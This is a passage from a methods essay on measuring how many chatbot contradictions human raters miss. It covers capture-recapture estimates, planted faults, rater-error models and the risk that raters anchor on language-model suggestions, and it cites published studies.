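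The same assumptions give an estimate of how many contradictions neither rater saw. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and fish again. If 45% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 45% of all the fish. For two raters, the formula is

*N* = *A* × *B* / *S*

For self-contradictions, this gives an estimated total of 101 × 101 / 45, or about 227. The two raters flagged 157 different turns between them, which leaves about 70 contradictions that neither flagged.

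| Label | Flags in common | Turns flagged by either rater | Estimated faults | Estimated faults that neither saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 45 | 157 | 227 | 70 |
| Partner contradiction | 74 | 228 | 308 | 80 |
| Repetition | 76 | 182 | 219 | 37 |

On this reading, 13.9% of the chatbots' turns contained a self-contradiction, although the average rater flagged only 6.2% of turns. Sampling error alone gives the estimate of 227 a range of about 190 to 260, and the assumptions behind the estimate add more uncertainty than that.

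### The same flags with false alarms

Raters do raise false alarms, and two raters' flags aren't enough to work out how many. At the opposite extreme, if each rater caught every real contradiction and every flag they didn't share was a false alarm, there would be only 45 contradictions. Many combinations of misses and false alarms between the two extremes fit the data equally well.

| Assumption | Real self-contradictions | Share of turns | Recall | False alarms per rater |
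|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 227 | 13.9% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Some misses and some false alarms | 100 | 6.1% | 0.66 | 35 |
| No misses | 45 | 2.8% | 1.00 | 56 |

In every row, each rater flags about 101 turns, about 45 of which the other rater also flags. Collecting more conversations with two raters each would reduce the sampling error but would not show which row is right. Finch and colleagues did not report precision or recall for the human raters because there was no reason to treat either round of labels as more correct than the other.

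An evaluator can learn more through adjudication, where someone compares each disputed turn with the earlier turn it supposedly contradicts and decides whether the flag is right. Suppose an adjudicator accepted 60 of the 112 disputed flags and all 45 flags that both raters made. Each rater would then have found about 75 real contradictions, recall would be 45/75, or 60%, and the estimated total number of contradictions would be 75 × 75 / 45, or 125. Instead of using adjudication, the evaluator can plant faults in the conversations.

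### Missed faults and differences of opinion

Two studies looked more closely at why raters disagree, and their findings differ. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had three Mechanical Turk workers mark every factual error in 21 computer-written reports of basketball games, averaging 289 words each. The workers could look up the real statistics. They earned $8 per report, for about 25 minutes' work, and had qualified by finding at least 70% of the known errors in a trial text. Of the 18 people who tried the test, ten made no effort and four passed, one of whom then declined the work.

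The three workers found 418 errors. For 117 of these errors, one worker had marked nothing, which was the most common kind of disagreement. Thomson and Reiter inspected these cases and concluded that the worker had usually missed a real error. If all 117 were misses, the average worker found about 91% of the errors.

That result fits the view that flags other raters don't match are mostly problems those raters missed, but the method made such a result more likely. The final list included only errors that at least two workers had marked, so it left out anything only one worker noticed, whether a false alarm or a subtle error. A wrong score in a basketball report also has a definite correction, while many inconsistencies in conversation are open to interpretation.

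In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) studied contradictions by eight chatbots, all now obsolete. They asked the chatbots questions that followed up on something said earlier, and used an automatic detector to pick out replies that were probably contradictory. Three Mechanical Turk workers then judged each reply against one earlier message, no more than five messages before the question, so they had little to remember.

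When at least one worker saw a contradiction in a machine-written reply, the other two agreed in only 30.4% of cases. Sato and colleagues report 78.4% for the human-written contradictions that Nie and colleagues collected. They suggest this is because chatbots tend to write ambiguously. In one example, a speaker has just had a promising interview. The chatbot, continuing as that speaker, says it went well "because they called me back to set up an interview". This is a contradiction if there was only one interview, but makes sense if the employer wanted a second.

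The 78.4% is probably too high. It matches the 6,214 unanimous cases that Nie and colleagues report in an appendix, but their percentages and main text give 4,121, which would make it 70.7%. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because people had deliberately written a contradiction into every human case. No one flagged about half of the chatbots' replies, so workers had many more sound replies that they could flag by mistake.

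Neither problem explains the whole gap. Excluding replies that only one worker flagged removes most stray false alarms. Among the rest, all three workers agreed on 77% of the human-written contradictions but, judging by Sato and colleagues' totals, only about half of the machine-written ones. Ambiguity is a reasonable explanation for much of that difference.

A preliminary experiment by Sato and colleagues also suggests that many lone flags are false alarms. Ten workers judged each of 3,500 replies, and at least one worker flagged 1,172 of them. Of those, 716 (61%) received only one flag. If every worker had a 44% chance of spotting any real contradiction, only about 2% of contradictions would receive exactly one flag. A false-alarm rate of 2.5% per worker would produce about 700 lone flags, close to the observed number. Some lone flags could still mark real contradictions that hardly anyone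 notices.

The ABC-Eval raters probably produced a mixture of misses and false alarms, as in the middle row of the table above. They were better trained than most crowdworkers, but they had more chances to miss an inconsistency than the workers in either of these studies because they had to find the earlier turn themselves. If a rater didn't flag a clash as plain as Friday against Saturday, they most likely missed it, but if they didn't flag "usually safe" against "safe", it could easily be a difference of opinion.

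### When both raters find the easy faults

Capture-recapture also assumes that one rater's misses are unrelated to the other's. If both raters find the easy contradictions and miss the hard ones, their flags overlap more than they would under that assumption, and the estimated total is too low.

Suppose 1,634 turns contain 380 contradictions. Raters have a 70% chance of finding each of 80 easy ones and a 15% chance of finding each of 300 hard ones.

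| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 80 | 300 | 380 |
| Found by each rater | 56 | 45 | 101 |
| Found by both | 39 | 7 | 46 |
| Found by neither | 7 | 217 | 224 |

These invented raters produce almost the same flags as the real ones, and capture-recapture gives almost the same estimate, 222 contradictions. It predicts that neither rater saw 66 of them, when the true number is 224. In general, the estimate is too low by a factor of

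1 + (*s* / *m*)²

where *m* is the average chance of finding a fault and *s* is the standard deviation of that chance across faults. If every fault is equally hard to find, *s* is zero and the estimate is right.

The three-person checks that Nie and colleagues ran on their human-written contradictions allow a rough test with real people.

| Checkers who recognised the contradiction | Dialogues | Share |
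|---|---|---|
| None | 484 | 8% |
| One | 497 | 8% |
| Two | 1,211 | 19% |
| All three | 4,121 | 65% |

An average checker recognised about 81% of the contradictions. This is far above the 44% in ABC-Eval, but the checkers had a much easier task because they judged only one turn in each dialogue.

If an evaluator had hired only two of the three checkers, capture-recapture would have predicted about 72 contradictions that neither recognised. The actual number would have been about 650, including 484 that none of the three recognised. Many of those 484 may have been failed attempts at writing a contradiction, but even without any of them, the two checkers would have missed about 166 that the third recognised, more than twice the prediction.

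Hard faults make the estimate too low, while unmatched false alarms make it too high because they look like faults that one rater found and the other missed. The figure of 227 self-contradictions is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit.

### Recall for different kinds of fault

Raters can notice some faults far more often than others, which a single recall figure doesn't show. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had ten trained Mechanical Turk workers mark errors in each of about 1,300 news paragraphs, most of them machine-written. The paragraphs were only about 80 to 145 words long. In pilot studies, most of the errors that workers marked were real, but each worker had only a low to moderate chance of noticing any particular error, so Dou and colleagues assigned ten workers to each paragraph.

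They then compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine.

| Error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Needless repetition | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Text unrelated to the opening sentence, or contradicting it | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Incoherence | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.09 | 0.51 |

These recall figures are too low to use directly. Dou and colleagues scored the marks word by word, so a worker who marked one word of a contradictory sentence got little credit when others had marked the whole sentence. If one of the other nine workers raised a false alarm, it also counted as something the tenth had missed. But they scored every type of error this way, and workers still did almost four times as well on repetition as on self-contradiction.

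Like the ABC-Eval overlap, the precision of 0.51 is hard to interpret because a worker's correct mark can be counted as wrong when the other workers miss the same contradiction. If every mark were right and each worker had a 9% chance of marking any given contradiction, the other nine workers would together confirm only 57% of one worker's marks. The 0.51 figure therefore doesn't establish that about half of the marked self-contradictions were wrong.

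Thomson and Reiter found smaller differences in the same direction. One of the three workers had marked nothing for 23% of wrong numbers and 20% of wrong names, but for 9 of the 19 errors that depended on context (47%). In one such error, the statement that a player "added" 15 points comes right after a description of his opponents' scoring, which wrongly implies that he played for them. Every word in such an error can be correct by itself, as in turn 26.

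Evaluators should measure recall separately for each type of fault they report. If raters find most repetitions but few contradictions, the raw counts can make a chatbot look more repetitive than contradictory when the opposite is true.

### Planting faults

To measure recall directly, an evaluator can insert contradictions into some conversations, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many the raters flag. If raters flag 22 of 50 planted contradictions, estimated recall is 44%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, works well even with small numbers:

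[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of planted faults that raters found, *n* is the number planted, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Planted | Found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11 | 27–63% |
| 50 | 22 | 31–58% |
| 100 | 44 | 35–54% |
| 200 | 88 | 37–51% |
| 400 | 176 | 39–49% |

About 100 planted contradictions are enough to tell whether raters find roughly a third or roughly half of them. Comparing local with global contradictions requires about 100 of each. With 50 of each, even a difference of 20 percentage points would barely be distinguishable from chance.

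The formula treats every judgment as independent, which is wrong when several people rate the same planted fault. If ten raters each read the same 20 planted faults, the evaluator has 200 judgments but only 20 faults, and some will be easy for everybody. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of judgments by

1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

where *k* is the number of raters per fault and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers. With a correlation of 0.3, the 200 judgments are worth only about 54 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 7 to 13 points. It is better to plant 200 different faults and have one person read each.

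Planted faults also need to be rare, because raters may flag more readily when faults are common, which would inflate the measured recall. Planting one fault in every second conversation raises the prevalence of faults by about three percentage points when conversations have 30 turns. At that rate, 200 planted faults require 400 conversations, so it makes sense to spread them through the whole evaluation instead of running a separate test.

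Making the planted faults as subtle as real ones is harder. In the collection by Sato and colleagues, a detector trained on human-written contradictions classified 95% of human-written test cases correctly but only 54–66% of the chatbots' replies, when guessing would give 50%. The detector was a small language model by today's standards, not a person, but its results suggest that the two kinds of contradiction differ. Contradictions that people write on purpose are probably clearer than those chatbots produce by accident.

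Such contradictions can even be recognisable by their style alone. Nie and colleagues took dialogues that ended in a human-written contradiction and deleted the earlier turns that it contradicted, so the contradiction was no longer there. A detector that read each dialogue as one continuous text had scored 97% on the main test, but it classified only 34% of these altered dialogues correctly. It had evidently learned to recognise the style of a contradictory turn, and experienced raters might learn to do the same.

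Evaluators can avoid this by changing the earlier turn instead of the later one. Suppose a chatbot advised baking a tart on Saturday in both turn 4 and turn 26. An evaluator could change turn 4 to Friday and leave turn 26 as the chatbot wrote it, after checking that no turn in between mentions Saturday. Raters who see the unaltered conversation serve as a control, because any who flag turn 26 have raised a false alarm.

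An evaluator can vary the distance between two contradictory turns by adding turns between them, as Nie and colleagues did. They inserted an unrelated pair of turns chosen at random, which a person would find odd, so turns added for human raters should fit the conversation.

Researchers should also compare the two turns involved in each planted fault side by side to confirm that they really contradict each other. Keeping only the faults that test readers notice in the full conversation would remove the hard cases.

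### Estimating faults and rater errors together

Planted faults show how raters perform on average. Evaluators can estimate each rater's recall and false-alarm rate from ordinary labels using a model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every turn either has the fault or does not, that rater *j* flags a faulty turn with probability *r*ⱼ and a sound one with probability *f*ⱼ, and that raters' errors on a given turn are independent.

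A computer usually fits the model in steps:

1. Guess which turns are faulty, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate the prevalence of the fault, and each rater's recall and false-alarm rate, as if the guesses were right.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each turn is faulty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each turn by its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

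For a turn with a given set of flags, step 3 calculates

odds of a fault = *π*/(1 − *π*) × (*r*ⱼ/*f*ⱼ for each rater who flagged it) × ((1 − *r*ⱼ)/(1 − *f*ⱼ) for each rater who did not)

where *π* is the prevalence and all the terms are multiplied together. Take three raters who each have a recall of 0.44 and a false-alarm rate of 3%, with contradictions in 5% of turns.

| Raters who flag the turn | Probability of a contradiction |
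|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | 20% |
| Two | 87% |
| Three | 99% |

When raters differ in skill, the model gives more weight to flags from raters who rarely raise false alarms, whereas a majority vote weights all flags equally.

The model needs at least three ratings of the same turn. For each label, two raters provide three independent pieces of information (how often each flags a turn and how often both do), but the model has five unknowns: the prevalence, two recalls and two false-alarm rates. Three raters provide seven pieces of information for seven unknowns. Drawing pairs from a larger pool doesn't solve the problem, because it still doesn't measure how three people rate the same turn. With ABC-Eval's double labels, the model's estimate could therefore still be anywhere from 45 to 227 self-contradictions.

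Even with three raters, estimates for individual raters will be rough when faults are rare. A rater who labels 20 conversations of 30 turns sees 300 chatbot turns, of which about 15 contain a contradiction at 5% prevalence. Even if the evaluator knew which 15, the margin of error on that rater's recall would be about 25 percentage points. With 60 conversations, the most one person could label per task in ABC-Eval, the margin would be about 15 points.

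The model can't detect faults that everyone misses. Suppose half of the contradictions are easy, with a recall of 80%, and the other half are so hard that nobody flags them. The model will estimate half the true number of contradictions and a recall of 80%, although the real recall is 40%. Planted faults help here too, because the evaluator can enter them as turns with known answers. If the model estimates recall at 80% but raters find only 40% of well-made planted faults, the raters are probably missing the same faults.

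### Combining three raters' flags

Many evaluators take a majority vote, which works well when each rater finds most of the faults. Thomson and Reiter kept the errors that at least two of their three workers had marked, and found that hiring five workers made little difference. But when each rater finds fewer than half of the faults, a majority vote keeps fewer of them than a single rater finds.

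The next table applies several rules for combining answers to 1,000 turns with 50 contradictions, using the same three independent raters, each with a recall of 0.44 and a false-alarm rate of 3%. These raters are hypothetical and don't describe the Surge workers, because the recall comes from the interpretation of ABC-Eval that assumes raters raise no false alarms.

| Rule | Contradictions found, out of 50 | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
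|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 22 | 29 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All three must flag the turn | 4 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| At least two must flag it | 21 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Any one flag is enough | 41 | 83 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The majority vote removes nine tenths of the false alarms but finds slightly fewer contradictions than one person would, at three times the cost. Its recall is

3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³

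because either exactly two raters or all three have to find the fault. Subtracting the recall of a single rater, *r*, leaves

*r*(1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1)

which is negative whenever *r* is below one half. If most people would miss a given contradiction, most of any three people will probably miss it too. Adding raters makes this worse, since a majority of five would have a recall of only 0.39.

A majority vote also changes the mix of contradictions found. In the invented example with 80 easy and 300 hard contradictions, hard ones make up 45% of what one rater finds but only 22% of what a majority of three finds. If the hard contradictions are mostly global, a majority vote will overstate the share of a chatbot's contradictions that are local.

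Counting every flag nearly doubles recall but produces two false alarms for each real contradiction. Having an adjudicator review every flag keeps most of the gain in recall. In the example, the three raters flag 124 of the 1,000 turns, or about two per conversation. An adjudicator who always judged correctly would keep the 41 real contradictions and reject all 83 false alarms. One who misjudged 10% of the real contradictions and 10% of the false alarms would keep 37 contradictions and accept eight false alarms, for a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.82.

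This works because an adjudicator sees both turns side by side and only has to decide whether they conflict. Raters should point to the earlier turn whenever they flag a contradiction, so that the adjudicator doesn't have to search for it. Adjudicators should not know how many people flagged a turn, because they would doubt a lone flag before reading the turns.

For ambiguous cases, such as the second interview, a single adjudicator's decision is only one more opinion. Two adjudicators could judge these cases separately, and the evaluator could report the turns they disagree on as their own category. Forcing a yes or no would hide that users might also read the reply in different ways.

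Adjudication can't recover the nine contradictions that none of the three raters flagged. An evaluator could check a random sample of the other 876 turns, but only about 1% of those contain a contradiction, so checking 300 would find about three. Each check would also take a long time, because no rater has pointed to an earlier turn to compare. Estimating how many contradictions the raters missed takes less work with planted faults. The evaluator measures the share of planted faults that all three raters miss. If it is well above the 18% expected when raters miss faults independently, the raters are overlooking the same contradictions.

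## Showing raters faults that a machine has found

If every rater misses a contradiction, an adjudicator never gets to judge it. A language model may still find it, and raters can then check the faults the model lists against the conversation. But raters might accept listed faults that aren't real, or stop looking for faults the model missed. When a rater changes an answer after seeing such a list, it is hard to tell whether they recognised a fault or just deferred to the model.

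### The SODA-EVAL experiment

In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça and colleagues had five volunteers from their research lab rate 100 responses written by GPT-3.5. The volunteers were graduates with a background in linguistics or language technology, so the results don't describe crowdworkers. For each response, the volunteers read the dialogue up to that point and gave a score from 1 (awful) to 5 (excellent). They then saw a list of the issues GPT-4 had found in the response, but not the score GPT-4 had given it, and could change their own score.

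| | First score | After seeing GPT-4's list |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the raters | 0.7455 | 0.8601 |
| Correlation between the raters' average and GPT-4's score | 0.7303 | 0.8248 |

The agreement figure is the average correlation between one rater's scores and the mean of all the raters' scores. If that mean includes the rater's own scores, as the description implies, the figure is higher than the correlation between two raters would be. For five equally similar raters, 0.7455 and 0.8601 correspond to correlations of about 0.44 and 0.67 between any two of them.

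Most revisions lowered the score, and raters revised a score only when GPT-4 had listed an issue. Two of the five raters' scores moved much closer to GPT-4's, while one rater's hardly moved. Coherence faults led to the largest changes. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that raters under high cognitive load had missed faults, particularly contradictions between distant turns, and that GPT-4's list made up for this.

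### Does load explain the revisions?

The experiment neither measured nor varied cognitive load, and several of the findings have other explanations. To see who benefited most, Mendonça and colleagues calculated each rater's "error" as the distance from GPT-4's score, so a rater who adopted a mistaken GPT-4 score would count as having improved. The rater whose scores hardly changed may have ignored the list, or may have caught most of the faults the first time and had nothing to revise.

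Coherence faults could lead to the largest score changes even if raters missed them no more often than other faults. The scoring guide lists self-contradiction as an example of a major issue that warrants the lowest score, and most of the responses that GPT-4 scored 1 or 2 had problems with coherence or common sense. A rater who gave a response 5 and then accepts that it contains a contradiction might therefore lower the score by several points. Counting how many raters changed their scores for each kind of fault would be a better test of what they had missed than measuring how much the scores changed.

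The rise in agreement is also weak evidence that raters found more faults, because all five saw the same list. Suppose that each rater moves a share *w* of the way from their own score to GPT-4's, without checking anything. If two raters' scores correlate at *r*, and each rater's scores correlate with GPT-4's at *c*, the new correlation between the two raters is

*r*′ = [(1 − *w*)²*r* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*c* + *w*²] / [(1 − *w*)² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*c* + *w*²]

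provided that all the scores are equally spread out. The first-round figures give *r* ≈ 0.44 and *c* ≈ 0.54. With *w* at about 0.3, *r*′ comes to 0.67, which is the observed rise. Raters could therefore have produced all of it by drifting less than a third of the way towards the machine. They couldn't see GPT-4's scores, but a list that includes a contradiction is a strong hint.

No group got a second look without help, either. The responses for which GPT-4 listed nothing are a poor substitute for such a group, even though raters could revise those scores and never did. An empty list suggests that a response is sound, and these responses probably had fewer faults to find.

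Still, the raters had probably overlooked some real faults, since most of GPT-4's suggestions were good and the raters had the expertise to reject bad ones. But the experiment can't show how many of the revisions were corrections, or whether cognitive load contributed to the original misses.

### How many of GPT-4's issues were real

In a separate check of 200 responses, three volunteers judged whether GPT-4 was right about each. They accepted its verdict for 86% of responses on average, but individual raters ranged from 77% to 91%, and their kappa was only 0.36. The next table shows how often a majority upheld the verdicts most relevant here.

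| GPT-4's verdict | Responses | Upheld by a majority |
|---|---|---|
| No issue | 61 | 92% |
| Coherence | 43 | 77% |
| Common sense | 16 | 73% |
| Repetition | 18 | 61% |

The great majority of GPT-4's mistakes were false alarms. If its lists in the rating experiment were about as accurate, nearly a quarter of the coherence issues shown to raters were false, and raters were probably wrong to lower some scores. Mendonça and colleagues didn't include any issues they knew to be false, so the experiment can't show how often raters accepted one.

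The figure for repetition is particularly uncertain because it comes from 18 responses, which gives a 95% interval of 39–80%. The printed guidelines also wrongly define repetition as inferring information that the dialogue doesn't contain, and put the actual definition of repetition under fluency. Raters who followed them exactly would have rejected correct flags.

The 92% for responses with no issue is probably too high. The volunteers were checking GPT-4's verdict instead of searching for faults themselves, so a contradiction that both they and GPT-4 missed would count as a correct "no issue". The GPT-4 version dates from 2023. Current models should raise fewer false alarms, but an evaluator would need to measure how raters respond to their verdicts.

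### A second look without help

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, included both of the missing controls, although they studied machine translation. Their raters, professional translators who regularly do this work, marked every error in translated news articles and gave its type and severity. In a second round, each translator revised an existing set of marks without knowing whether it was their own, another translator's or an automatic system's. They could delete, change or add marks.

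| Marks under revision | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|
| The translator's own | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another translator's | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system's | 25–29% | 174–202% |

All figures are percentages of the initial marks, and the ranges cover two language pairs, Chinese to English and English to German. The percentages for automatic marks are high partly because the automatic systems marked few errors. Translators working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many.

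When translators reread their own annotations, with no new information, they added 30% more error marks in one language pair and 41% more in the other. If chatbot raters behave similarly, a second look alone could account for a good part of the change in *SODA-EVAL*. It may even find more errors than the machine does. For every 100 errors that translators marked from scratch, the percentages imply that they ended up with about 120–130 after rereading their own annotations, but only about 90–100 when they started from automatic marks. This calculation is rough because the percentages are averages over individual translators.

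To test whether translators trusted existing marks too much, Riley and colleagues added false ones to one document in each language pair. They randomly picked one or two words that no translator had marked and labelled them as a major error. Translators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8% in English to German. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few people accepted far more than the rest, including one who kept 78.8%. Random marks are fairly easy to reject, whereas a language model's false suggestions can be persuasive, as they were in *STORYSUMM*.

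Ratings still improved. Riley and colleagues compared marks from groups that had no translators in common and had not revised the same marks. When both groups had revised a set of marks, the overlap between them (character-level F1) rose from 0.31 to 0.36 in one Chinese-to-English comparison and from 0.32 to 0.39 in the matching English-to-German one. A shared list can't explain this increase, though it might in *SODA-EVAL*. Translators who started from automatic marks also took 2–12% less time than those who started from nothing, and they agreed better with these revised ratings in every comparison but one, which was a tie.

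These results make it more plausible that suggestions can help people rate chatbots. But the translation raters were experts, and they had the original and the translation side by side. It is unclear whether crowdworkers would gain as much when 21 other turns separate the two contradictory statements.

### Do raters stop looking beyond the list?

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested this with 21 professional translators and a GPT-4-based tool that marked likely errors in advance. They planted nonsense in some translations, such as "the meeting squirrels are never", and made sure the tool left it unmarked. Translators who had the tool's marks caught 71% of the planted errors, while those who didn't caught 56%.

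The translators' scores were less reassuring. Translators with the tool scored the damaged translation lower than the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those without it. An error such as squirrels in a sentence about a meeting is also much easier to notice than an inconsistency such as a tart that moves from Friday to Saturday. After encountering a planted error that the tool had missed, translators accepted 73% of its other marks, down from 84%, so they were evidently judging its reliability as they worked.

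Translators added no marks to 88% of the passages in which the tool had marked nothing. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool missed few errors, but it could also be that translators trusted the tool too much when it found nothing.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the psychological term for the pull of a previously seen value or suggestion on a person's judgment. It can make raters more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 Mechanical Turk workers rate replies from three simple, now obsolete chatbots on a scale with no upper limit. Some workers also saw a reference reply with a value of 100 for both readability and coherence.

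The reference raised average ratings from 59 to 73 when both questions were on one screen, and from 61 to 69 when each question had its own screen. Consistency rose in three of the four comparisons, most of all for coherence on its own screen, from 0.15 to 0.73. Some of this may be a real improvement, because on an open-ended scale people need to know what a number like 100 stands for. But Santhanam and colleagues had no correct ratings to compare with, so nobody can tell which group rated more accurately. The rise in agreement in *SODA-EVAL* has the same problem.

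Suggestions from a language model can anchor raters more strongly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 Prolific workers to label the themes in quotations from community discussions. Five workers labelled each quotation, with or without suggestions from a model. A majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing its suggestions, and 81–87% when they could see them. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without seeing its suggestions, and 38% when the form had already highlighted them.

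Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' majority labels as the standard for grading GPT-4. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels that workers chose after seeing its suggestions. Workers failed the comprehension questions about as often in every group, so careless clicking doesn't seem to explain the difference. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster.

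People may have less reason to defer to a machine's suggestion about whether Friday and Saturday are the same day than to one about themes, which are a matter of interpretation. But they could defer just as much on ambiguous contradictions, such as "usually safe" against "safe". An evaluator should therefore calculate agreement from the answers that raters gave before they saw any suggestions. *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2018) examined several such biases in judgments of search results and found that they lowered label quality and affected the ranking of the search systems.

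### What to show with a suggestion

Raters may defer less when they see the evidence for a fault without the machine's opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ten kinds of help for Prolific raters checking facts in sentences from Google's chatbot Gemini. The AI checker was correct on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of unaided raters was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the raters did better, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Overall accuracy was 89.3% when the raters decided those sentences and the checker decided the rest.

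Jain and colleagues then gave raters help with the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the checker's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the checker too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With that kind of help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that raters got about 85% of the difficult sentences right. But as raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping and the most leading kinds of help made their ratings worse. An evaluator who runs a study for weeks should therefore keep testing whether the suggestions help.

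For a contradiction, the evidence is simply the two turns side by side, as an adjudicator would see them.

The form can also discourage raters from rejecting a suggestion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 Prolific workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, some with deliberate errors. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This half rejected fewer figures than the others and let more of the wrong ones through. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

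Workers caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and 77% of those that came from the wrong row or column of the table, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules of the task. Unannounced changes of advice may be similarly hard to catch, since raters have to remember that the instructions count them as contradictions. Beck and colleagues also found that people with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. A short questionnaire about attitudes to AI, given some days earlier so that it doesn't influence the ratings, could help explain why some raters defer more than others.

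### Critiques of AI-written code

AI companies have studied model-written criticism mostly in programming, where it is easier to establish whether a fault is real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from OpenAI. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. A version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques found many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

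The model also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors who edited the model's critiques were about as thorough as the model alone. They reported fewer invented bugs than the model did, but more than contractors working without it. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the model on answers, mostly not about code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When the model reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The 6% is a useful control, but the comparison favours the model because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless"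 answers in general.

OpenAI's later code reviewer raises fewer issues on purpose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. When the reviewer commented on code, the programmer changed the code in 52.7% of cases. That is only a rough guide to how many comments were right, because programmers can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one. In slightly rearranged form, Trębacz and colleagues propose that a comment is worth showing when

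*P* × *B* > *V* + (1 − *P*) × *D*

where *P* is the chance that the comment is correct, *B* is the benefit of catching the fault, *V* is the cost of checking the comment, and *D* is the damage that a false alarm does.

For contradictions, *V* is small because the rater only has to read two turns. Suppose finding a contradiction is worth 10*V*, and a false alarm does 2*V* of harm on top of the effort of checking it. Then any suggestion with more than a 25% chance of being right is worth showing. Raters can therefore work with a longer list of suggestions than programmers would tolerate.

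Showing raters machine-found faults would work less well with a very good chatbot. If 1,000 turns contain five contradictions, and a model finds all five but also flags 1% of the other turns, only about a third of its suggestions are real. Raters who reject two of every three suggestions may start rejecting them out of habit.

### A procedure for assisted rating

These findings suggest the following procedure, which nobody seems to have tested as a whole on long chatbot conversations.

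1. Raters label the whole conversation without help. When they flag a contradiction, they give the number of the earlier turn. The software then locks these answers.
2. The evaluator randomly gives half of the raters a list of suggestions. The others get a second look at the same conversation, with the same pay and time but no list.
3. For each suggested contradiction, the rater sees both turns in their original wording, with their numbers, and answers "they contradict each other", "they don't" or "can't tell". The form leaves out the model's verdict, explanation and confidence, and every answer takes the same effort.
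4. Some of the suggestions are false ones that the evaluator has added.
5. The evaluator also plants some contradictions and keeps them off the list, to see whether raters with suggestions still look for others.
6. The evaluator keeps and reports the answers from before and after separately.

The first step preserves raters' independent judgment and may also make them less likely to defer to the machine. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide for themselves first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages, annotators also saw the model's answers only after giving their own. The model still found examples they had overlooked, such as a remark that some food didn't look vegetarian.

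The best false suggestions are probably ones that a model has made and that adjudicators rejected in a pilot. They are more tempting than random pairs of turns, so they better show how often raters will accept the model's mistakes. The difference between individual raters is also worth reporting. Suppose a model lists 40 real contradictions and 12 false ones, which is about as accurate as GPT-4's coherence flags, and a rater accepts 38 of the real ones. If the rater also accepts three of the false ones, precision is 93%. If the rater instead accepts nine, about the same share as the translator who kept 78.8% of the false marks, precision falls to 81%.

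The model that writes the suggestions should come from a different developer than the chatbots under evaluation. In the translation study by Zouhar and colleagues, the tool was based on GPT-4, and both the tool and the translators who used it ranked a system built on GPT-4 first. That system may have been the best, but the study can't rule out bias towards GPT-4's output.

The control group shows how much of the improvement comes from the suggestions. In this invented example, each group reads conversations with 100 planted contradictions.

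| Group | Found on the first pass | Found after the second look |
|---|---|---|
| With suggestions | 44 | 78 |
| Second look only | 44 | 55 |

Without the second group, an evaluator would credit the suggestions with 34 extra contradictions. Comparing against that group lowers the estimate to 23, with a margin of error of about 13. If the difference had been close to zero, it would have been simpler to pay raters to read the conversation twice.

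### The birthday dinner with suggestions

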